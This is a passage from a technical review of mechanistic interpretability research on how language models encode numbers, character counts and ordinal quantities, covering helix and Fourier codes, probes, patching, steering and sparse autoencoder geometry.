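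They were cautious about long periods, but included 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The caution is justified. A wave of period 100 completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so the data cannot show it repeating. Its sine also has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself over this range, so it partly duplicates the linear component. A smooth localized code also has its greatest power at the lowest frequencies, as the ring of 12 values showed. The evidence for a periodic code therefore comes from periods 2, 5 and 10.

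Even for period 2, the spectrum alone was not enough evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear spike at this period when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, possibly because an odd count has no measured frequency at exactly ½. They kept the period because it improved their patching results and because neurons in later layers responded to it.

### Patching in the fitted numbers

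To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched reconstructed vectors into the number's token. They reconstructed each vector using the helix, its circles without the linear component, the first nine principal components, or a polynomial with powers of a up to the ninth. The table gives the largest average rise in the right answer's score at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the model's own vector. A value above 100 per cent means the reconstruction raised the score more than the model's own vector did.

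| Task | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovers more of the real vector's effect than PCA does, even though PCA uses the nine directions with the most variance and the helix is constrained to a formula. The circles alone, without the linear component, do nearly as well. The polynomial, a smooth curve with the same number of terms, recovers only 37 per cent.

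PCA beats the helix on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The polynomial does as well as the helix on division, so that result doesn't favor a periodic description. Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a, yet the helix recovers just about two-thirds of the effect. GPT-J's number vectors evidently contain useful information that the helix's nine terms miss.

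Several checks make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the addition result. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat PCA on the remaining 20 per cent. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no effect on the answer. Deleting the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

A straight-line code would have to be extremely accurate to support exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. The method often fails because an R² of 0.997 over the range 0 to 99 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an error above 0.5 is enough to select the wrong number. Kantamneni and Tegmark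 suggest that the circles work as a form of error correction.

### From operands to answer in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm, the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found in networks trained on modular addition. For a prompt such as "12 + 37 =", they describe four steps:

1. The model represents 12 and 37 as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
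3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for 49, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few heads, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports this outline. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 84 per cent of the heads' total effect. Of these, eleven carry the operands, five write the answer, and four in layers 15 to 18 do some of both. The MLPs matter more than attention, and 11 of the 28 account for 95 per cent of the MLPs' total effect. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did.

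The individual neurons also fit the description. About 1 per cent of them, 4,587 neurons, were enough for GPT-J to solve 80 per cent of the problems with the rest held at their average activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons, before its nonlinear function, as

N(a, b) = Σ cₜ·t + Σ c_T,t·cos(2π(t − d_T,t)/T)

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T for the four periods, and the constants c and d differ between neurons. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75 per cent of the performance. Up to layer 18, the terms in a and b dominated, and from layer 19 the terms in a + b did. An SAE's latents for the same task could look quite different from these neurons, a possibility taken up later.

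Adding the angles in the third step requires multiplying waves in a by waves in b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate where GPT-J does this. They also found the a + b helix less effective in Llama3.1-8B, which they tentatively attribute to its different kind of MLP. The roles of attention and MLPs in GPT-J also differ from those in GPT-2-XL, where attention supplied most of the short periods. Because the studies used different models and methods, each account may be correct for its own model.

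GPT-J's mistakes fit a code that gets the last digit right but sometimes gets the tens wrong. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Missed carries do not explain the low answers, which were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The final scores had a strong component with period 10, which gives the numbers 10 above and below the right answer the next-highest scores. The scores also sloped downwards as the numbers increased, which favours the lower of the two.

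In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead interpret the arithmetic circuits of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J as a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180.

### What a spike measures

All this work started from spikes in a spectrum, and Fu and colleagues found the same spikes, at periods 2, 5 and 10, in every system they examined. These systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appear even without a model, in the spectrum of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

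Their theorem explains how such different systems can share a spectrum. Sort the N numbers into residue classes for a period T that divides N. Let μᵣ be the average vector of the class with remainder r, and μ the average of all the vectors. The total power at period T and its harmonics is

Φ_T = Σ ‖F(ℓ/T)‖², for ℓ = 1, …, T − 1

and it satisfies

(1/T)·Σ ‖μᵣ − μ‖² = Φ_T / N

The power thus measures how far apart the averages of the classes are. It contains no information about how widely the numbers in each class scatter around their average. The theorem has two parts:

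- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C on which no linear classifier is more accurate than 1/T + ε.

The first part holds for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used for their probes, because its best weights are all zero when the class averages coincide. A threshold placed by hand can sometimes do better if the classes are skewed in opposite directions. The earlier counterexample, the line A·r + B·m, proves the second part.

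Fu and colleagues also bounded how well the best direction separates the classes. Let Q be the largest ratio, along any direction, of the variance between classes to the variance within them. If λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest variances within classes along any direction, then

Φ_T / ((T − 1)·N·λ_max) ≤ Q ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min)

When the scatter is much larger in some directions than in others, these bounds are far apart, and the same power can occur with good or very poor separation.

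### The same spectrum with and without readable remainders

To see this in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 per cent at chance and 100 per cent for perfect classification:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

For the transformer, κ was 96 per cent for remainders mod 2 and 85 per cent mod 10, which means the probe read the last digit correctly for about 87 per cent of the numbers. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 95 and 78 per cent. The LSTM was at chance for both, despite its greater power at period 10. Its value of Q was about a hundred times smaller because its scatter within classes was so uneven, with λ_max 8,569 times λ_min. Adding residual connections like a transformer's reduced that ratio to 1,048 and raised κ to 85 per cent mod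 2 and 39 per cent mod 10.

They then retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text. Some versions limited how much text, or how many numbers, could appear together in the model's input, and others changed the numbers themselves.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text, 1,024 tokens visible | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
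| One number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| 64 tokens visible | 72.0% |
| 8 tokens visible | 51.7% |
| 2 tokens visible | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from elsewhere | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

All these models had nearly the same spectrum. How often each number token appears is enough to produce the spikes, but readable remainders depend on which words and which other numbers appear nearby. When trained further on six-digit and nine-digit sums, the model trained on the original text learned addition much faster than the one trained on random draws. The two models also differ in everything else that the random draws destroyed, so this comparison doesn't show that the readable remainders caused the faster learning.

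### How the tokenizer creates a modular problem

Transformers trained only on arithmetic can also learn to represent remainders in a form that probes can decode, but in these experiments this depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. Fu and colleagues trained randomly initialized transformers on addition. Probes decoded remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly when the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens. They performed near chance when the numbers were below 1,000 and each was a single token, and in that setting the spectrum also varied with the initialization and the training algorithm.

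Splitting a number forces the model to do modular arithmetic. In 123,456 + 700,800 = 824,256, the last token of the answer is 256, the remainder of 456 + 800 when divided by 1,000. In general, each token of the answer satisfies

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where γᵢ is the carry, 0 or 1. When every number is a single token, nothing wraps round. Fu and colleagues checked this explanation by training on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The spikes and readable remainders appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, and not when it gave most of them a token of their own.

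The base of the numerals determined which remainders the model learned. With addition in base 10, probes could read remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they could read remainders mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 and 15 each split into two coprime factors and 16 does not. Networks trained on arithmetic mod 113, which is prime and cannot be split this way, also use frequencies that vary from run to run.

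Large pretrained models learn from text that contains both kinds of signal. In eight of these models, ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98 per cent for remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. Results for other remainders varied more between models. Llama-3-8B reached 99.8 per cent mod 3 but was at chance mod 7, while DeepSeek-V3, the largest, reached 84.4 per cent mod 7 and 92.0 per cent mod 9. Other remainders can therefore be readable even when a model has a strong decimal pattern.

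The whole number is readable too, and in ordinary sentences as well as sums. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, whose number embeddings all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Building on a probe from *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), they trained one that scores each candidate n as

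Σ aⱼ·sin(fⱼ·n + φⱼ)·(W·x)ⱼ

where x is the activation vector, and the probe learns the matrix W and the size, frequency and phase of every wave. They tested it on numbers it had not seen in training, in sentences about cooking, medicine, dates and arithmetic. It recovered over 80 per cent of them at nearly every layer, and most of the exceptions were first or last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others.

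This is good evidence that the value keeps a stable form throughout the model. It is weaker evidence that the code consists of a few isolated periods, because a sum of many waves with adjustable frequencies can also fit a smooth, localized code. Štefánik and colleagues also report that strengthening the wave structure can reduce arithmetic errors, which suggests that models use this structure.

### Steering months with a probe for sums

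A spike in the spectrum shows that a model has a periodic component, a successful probe shows that later layers could read it, and only an intervention can show that the model uses it. These are separate findings. The LSTM's period-10 component was present but not readable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a circle in Llama3.1-8B that is readable but apparently plays no direct part in the calculation it seems suited to.

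Researchers asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to 24 months. Llama answered every question correctly when the month's number (January is 1) and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when they added up to more. Like other language models, Llama arranges the months in a circle, but if it found the answers by moving round that circle, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step.

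Feucht and colleagues located the calculation by searching for small sets of directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month, from one prompt to another. At the last token, the starting month and the offset were separate just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer was available just after it. However, no circle of answer months was reliably readable there until layers 22 to 25. The circle readable in layer 18 was of a different kind, because Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for a plain sum, and only later converts 14 to February.

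Experiments that copy activity between tasks support this account. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied activity from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across months, it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60 per cent of the time.

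To find the periods, they trained linear probes on addition prompts alone, using the last token's vector to predict cos(2π(a + b)/T) and sin(2π(a + b)/T) for every whole period T up to 150. The probes reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these matches the number of months in a year, days in a week or hours in a day. The periods also help explain the stray 114, because all six repeat together every 100 numbers and so cannot distinguish 14 from 114. Some other signal has to mark the hundreds, but it isn't necessary for answering questions about months.

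Steering means changing the activity along chosen directions to change the answer. To make Llama act as if the sum were n′, Feucht and colleagues read the pair (c, s) from the cosine and sine probes for each period, and moved the activity until the probes would read

(α·r·cos(2πn′/T), α·r·sin(2πn′/T)), with r = √(c² + s²)

In "What month is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting n′ to 6 should change the answer to June. Averaged over all the prompts, the most probable answer shifted towards the chosen month, day or hour, although the probes' training data contained no questions about months, days or hours.

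The intervention needed α = 10, which pushed the activity to ten times its usual distance from the centre of each circle. It was also unreliable across prompts, working for most targets in "Seven months after January" but largely failing in "Three months after January". For weekdays it worked best with Saturday counted as 0, while patching between weekdays and sums worked best with Monday counted as 5. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either. Steering alone therefore shows that these directions can influence the answer, but not how much they influence it at their normal strength.

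Removing neurons gives a better measure of that. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total, that write strongly to the directions carrying the sum. They set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Periods steered | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only those 28 in the MLP |
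|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 2, 5, 10 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

These neurons have periodic tuning curves themselves, so the waves don't come from PCA's choice of axes. The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period, and each neuron writes to the circle with the same period as its activity. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, Llama gave more probability to the neighbours of the right answer, much as GPT-2-XL made small errors without its short periods.

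Llama's MLPs may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. In problems about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset, as multiplying two waves requires. In plain addition, however, both readings of every neuron mixed the two numbers, so it remains unclear how Llama combines the angles there.

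## Localized codes for counts and order in language models

Short periods help GPT-J and Llama get the last digit of a sum exactly right. Language models also track quantities that never appear as numerals in the text, such as a count of how far along a line they are. In work that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced this count through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a localized code, in which ten latents with overlapping ranges cover the counts from 1 to 150.

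### Fitting the next word into a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where such text breaks, a model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The input contains none of these quantities, since each token reaches the model as an ID number that doesn't include the token's length.

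One of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves room for eight. The next word is "aluminum", which takes nine with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

For a larger dataset, they removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

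The researchers first used only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They then used a crosscoder with 10 million latents and attribution graphs, which map how latents excite and inhibit one another on a single prompt. The graph for the aluminum prompt contained latents for the position in the line, the width of the previous line, the distance to the limit and the planned next word.

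### Ten latents along one curve

Gurnee and colleagues computed tuning curves by averaging each latent's activation at every character count. Ten latents in layers 1 and 2 had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. One fires mainly between 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. At most counts, two latents are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the latents distinguish small counts more finely than large ones. Biological perception of number also gets coarser as numbers grow.

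The way Haiku builds the count may explain the widening. Five attention heads in the first layer produce most of the initial estimate. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention still on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Errors in this estimate should add up along the line and make long counts less certain.

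The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line, but the heads shift their attention at different distances from the line break, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, then applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Rebuilding the activity from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Ten latents can describe 150 counts because the two or three active at any moment interpolate the values between them.

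A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the code is a straight line, because linear probes also recover years from a curved representation. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² would correspond to a typical error of about five characters. A classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts also had a root mean squared error of five.

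Two interventions showed that Haiku uses the curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the leading principal components of the count to zero at one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they changed the count itself on the aluminum prompt by replacing the activation vector x with

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average vector for count c. They made the change at three adjacent early layers, on the last token, and shifted the count on the token before it to match. Haiku then kept or broke the line according to the new count, even when the change affected only the six-dimensional subspace.

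The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly pieces of code or delimiters.

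### How attention finds the end of the line

Haiku stores the width of a line on the line-break token, along a curve similar to the one for the character count. To find out how much space is left, it has to compare the two curves. Attention is suited to this, because a head scores a pair of tokens by a dot product. For a current count i and a line width k, with average vectors cᵢ and w_k, the score is

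score(i, k) = (W_Q·cᵢ)·(W_K·w_k)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Gurnee and colleagues found boundary heads whose matrices slide one curve along the other, so that the score peaks when k = i + ε for some small offset ε. Such a head attends to the previous line break when about ε characters remain, whether the lines are 40 or 140 characters wide.

A straight-line code would not allow this. If the vectors grew in proportion to the count and the width, the score would be proportional to their product, i·k. A count of 40 in a 50-character line would then get the same score as a count of 20 in a 100-character line, although 10 characters remain in the first case and 80 in the second. A line would also have to be very long to keep 150 neighbouring values from crowding together. The curve bends through several dimensions, so it can keep neighbours apart without vectors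 of very different lengths.

A single boundary head can't determine the distance, because its response rises and falls around its preferred distance, which makes it ambiguous in the same way as a single bump unit. For example, the output of one head in Haiku was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model resolves this ambiguity with sets of about three heads that have different offsets. In one set, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15.

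Two principal components explain 92 per cent of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. In the plane they span, the output of each of the three heads moves back and forth almost along a line, and the outputs add up to a curve with evenly spaced values. Removing this plane increased the loss mainly at line breaks. Substituting a different number of remaining characters in the aluminum prompt changed whether Haiku broke the line.

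Haiku compares the remaining space with the length of the next word about 90 per cent of the way through the model. If r characters remain and the next word needs l, the word fits when r − l ≥ 0. Haiku represents r and l in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. On a graph with r on one axis and l on the other, all the words that fit lie on one side of a diagonal, so a single weighted sum can separate them from the words that don't. If both quantities shared one direction, their contributions would merge, and a later layer could not separate the word's length from the remaining space.

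Gurnee and colleagues derived such a dividing plane from the average vectors and tested it on real text. It scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku cannot always predict the next word. They also found latents that fire only when the predicted word is too long to fit on the line, and these raise the probability of a line break. Other latents lower that probability when the word barely fits.

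### One smooth curve instead of several periods

The same count looks like a place code when each latent is plotted separately, and like a set of Fourier components when plotted with PCA. Several findings favour the localized description. Each of the count classifier's 150 outputs responds most strongly around its own value, with only two faint bands on either side. Crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, which widen at higher counts. A fixed set of circles would not easily produce this widening, because the angle on each circle changes by the same amount from 10 to 11 as from 140 to 141.

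However, the tiling is not completely fixed. Three latents in one dictionary all fire between about 20 and 45 characters. One fires in text of any width, the second mainly in text with long lines, and the third mainly when the end of the line is near. These latents therefore carry some information about the width as well as the count.

Three properties of the curve suggest a Fourier code, but the squeezed ring of 12 values had all of them without any periodic units. The faint bands are a form of ringing, a linear map slides the curve along itself, and sines and cosines fit the curve well, with Fourier components explaining at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components. In Haiku, the ringing also grows from layer to layer as the main peak narrows, as one would expect from a sharper code in a small space.

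This code differs from the one for numerals in its kernel. In GPT-J's helix, 37 is represented more like 47 than like 38. In Haiku, the representations of neighbouring character counts are the most similar, and similarity recovers only weakly at larger distances. Haiku therefore represents the count as one smooth curve with a localized kernel, and Fourier components are convenient axes for describing that curve.

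### The same count in open models

The broadest replication is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), by Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky. They tested several model families on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Model size did not determine performance. GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7 per cent of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

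The study trained a linear probe at every layer, chose the layer where the probe worked best, and measured how the average activation rotates with the count in the plane of the first two principal components.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Fitted period, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 155.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 154.2 |
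| Llama3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | 154.7 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 177.1 |

The stronger models have curves similar to Haiku's, but three components describe them about as well as six describe Haiku's, and none of these models has its clearest count in the first two layers. The lower dimension may simply reflect a coarser count. Llama's R² of 0.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters on lines of this length, and a code that blurs values so widely has a broad kernel, which needs fewer waves.

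Public SAEs for Llama and Gemma-2 contain latents with hill-shaped tuning curves like those in Haiku. One latent in Llama peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma near 69. The peaks of the 20 latents that varied most with position spanned almost the whole line. In both models, the directions these latents write were enough to reproduce most of the curve. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents often left out their connection with position.

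A fitted period of 155 does not establish a periodic code, because the lines were only 150 characters long and the curve makes about one turn over that range. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range in Llama-3.1-8B. A helix with a period of 155 explained 69 per cent of the variance for counts of 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent for counts of 20 to 300. The curve did not make a second turn in the three dimensions they examined, although a component with a true period of 155 would have brought 175 back to the same angle as 20.

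Todd and colleagues also found that Llama depends on these directions. Removing the top three principal components of the count at layer 5 raised its average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, but removing the three directions of the fitted helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The helix seems to approximate the count, and the model can evidently do without the helix's three directions.

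*Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) reproduced the structure in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but found a two-dimensional surface where the other studies found a curve. It averaged the activity separately for every combination of position and line width. Both descriptions can be right, because averaging over all widths collapses the surface into a curve. The surface also fits the latents in Haiku that respond to a position only at certain widths.

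Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) extend the comparison mechanism to new tasks in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One responds most in the earlier part of the sentence, one in the middle and one right at the end, and their combined output grows as the end approaches.

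The same heads track lengths that the prompt never states. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, Llama stored that length on the closing delimiters. Copying in the delimiters' activity from a prompt with shorter strings made Llama end the third string early. For two of the three heads, the query for a position in the string best matched the key for a string of that length, and the match showed ringing. The third head matched early positions with longer lengths. Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for strong output from these heads and found it at the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, hashes, table cells and lines of haiku. This work usefully extends the Haiku study to another model, but it is not a fully independent replication because two of its three authors also worked on that study.

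In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The count curve and accurate line breaks appeared together in a fairly abrupt transition. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

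In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in tasks other than line breaking. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. As in the Haiku study, they averaged the model's activations for each value and applied PCA. For the Gemma models, they also used public SAEs to count selective latents, defined as those whose peak activation is more than three times their mean.

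To see whether attention rearranges the values, they gave each head a twist score:

twist = 1 − corr(d_resid, d_Q)

Here d_resid lists the distances between all pairs of average vectors in the residual stream, and d_Q lists the distances between the same pairs after multiplication by the head's query matrix. A score of 0 means the head preserves the relative distances.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of variance | Probe score on new data | Selective latents among top 20, Gemma-2-2B | Largest twist, Gemma-2-2B | Largest twist, Qwen3-4B |
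|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% | 15 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% | 7 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% | 8 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Table columns also needed only one component, and probes identified them with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Bassi and Tomar conclude that a clean one-dimensional curve, tiled by latents, forms when a model can tell the value from the token itself. Quantities that require information from several positions, such as indentation and table rows, have more dimensions. The magnitude of a number has no orderly curve.

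The explanation does not fit bracket depth very well. A closing bracket can occur at any depth, and finding its depth normally requires tracking the brackets before it. A table column also depends on how many separators came before it. Bassi and Tomar note that the depth labels in their data correlated strongly with particular bracket characters, which may have made the task look more local than it is.

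The bracket result is also weak evidence for a localized code. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and depth 0 stood apart, so one component can hold most of the variance just by separating depth 0 from the rest. The clearest latents were one that detected depth 0, one that rose steadily with depth, and one that peaked at the greatest depth. These are much weaker evidence than ten latents with overlapping ranges would be. A localized code for table positions has better support, because Gurnee and colleagues had already found curves with ringing for both rows and columns in Haiku.

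Indentation in Qwen3-4B is the closest parallel to the boundary heads. The strongly twisting heads there rearranged the indentation values but kept them largely in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, compared with at most 0.23 for orders of magnitude. But there was no public SAE for Qwen3-4B, so Bassi and Tomar could not check whether latents tile the same representation that the heads rearrange. In their patching experiments, swapping the top three directions between tokens greatly reduced the probes' accuracy in every task, but they did not test whether it changed the models' own predictions.

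The irregular result for magnitudes is compatible with the helix. Bassi and Tomar gave all numbers from 10 to 99 one label and all numbers from 100 to 999 another. Averaging over such a group largely cancels components with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the method could not have found them even if they were strong.

### Comparing values and computing digits

A line break depends on whether two values are close, and a kernel with one main peak suits this comparison. A small error in the count shifts the estimate only slightly, so the model is wrong only when the next word nearly fills the remaining space. The decimal number code would work badly here because it makes values 10 apart nearly identical. A boundary head that used this code to detect 8 remaining characters would respond almost as strongly to 18. Softmax can suppress faint ripples in the kernel, but it cannot reliably suppress a second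 peak of nearly the same height.

Addition requires the opposite. An error of one makes the answer wrong, while numbers 10 apart are equivalent for working out the last digit, and a period-10 circle puts them at the same point. The code also depends on the text. Fu and colleagues traced the spikes in number representations to how often each numeral occurs in text, but the position in a line isn't written as a numeral, so it has no such frequencies.

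A line can be enough when a model only has to determine which of two values is larger. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that small transformers trained on comparisons between neighbouring items arrange all the items along a line by rank. In a pretrained language model, size adjectives from tiny to gigantic formed the tightest ordering, and each kind of order had its own subspace. This agrees with the running-maximum model of Hindupur and colleagues, which compared numbers mainly along a straight direction. The curve becomes useful when the model must also measure how far apart two values are, as the boundary heads do.

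Llama-3.1-8B uses both kinds of code, so the two tasks can be compared within one model. Todd and colleagues trained small additions to its weights to move its internal representations towards a chosen shape, without rewarding correct answers. The shape was a set of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for questions such as "What month is four months after June?", and the single-turn helix for line breaks. They also tried simpler targets, which either required only that a linear probe could read the right value or placed the values evenly along a line.

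| Training target | Accuracy on months | Average line-break error, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Correct value from a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| Circles for months, helix for line breaks | 73.3% | 7.3 |

For line breaks, training a probe to read the correct count gave nine-tenths of the improvement that the helix gave. For months, the best straight-line target gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the circles gave, and a period-2 component alone did slightly better than the line, at 63.0 per cent. The periodic shape therefore adds more where the model has to calculate a sum.

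This comparison is indirect, because the training also changed activity outside the target directions. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy on months rose from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying only the improved helix reduced the line-break error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. A more direct test would keep the quantity the same and change the task. For example, researchers could train a model to report whether the number of characters in a line is odd, then look for a period-2 component in its representation of the count.

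## How a sparse autoencoder divides a periodic code

The ten latents that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts tile a curve with a localized kernel. An SAE can produce very similar latents from a purely periodic code, because its sparsity penalty is lower for some ways of rebuilding a vector than for others. For simple codes, a little geometry gives the penalty for each.

### The cost of rebuilding a circle

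Suppose the activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has n latents whose decoder directions are unit vectors spaced evenly around it. The two directions on either side of a point are enough to rebuild it exactly. If neighbouring directions are δ = 360°/n apart and the point lies at an angle φ past the first one, the two latents need the activations

sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ

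The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of these activations. The sum is 1 when the point lies exactly on a decoder direction, and it is largest halfway between two. Averaged over the whole circle, with π/n in radians, it is

tan(π/n)/(π/n)

| Latents on the circle | Average L1 cost | Highest L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.009 |

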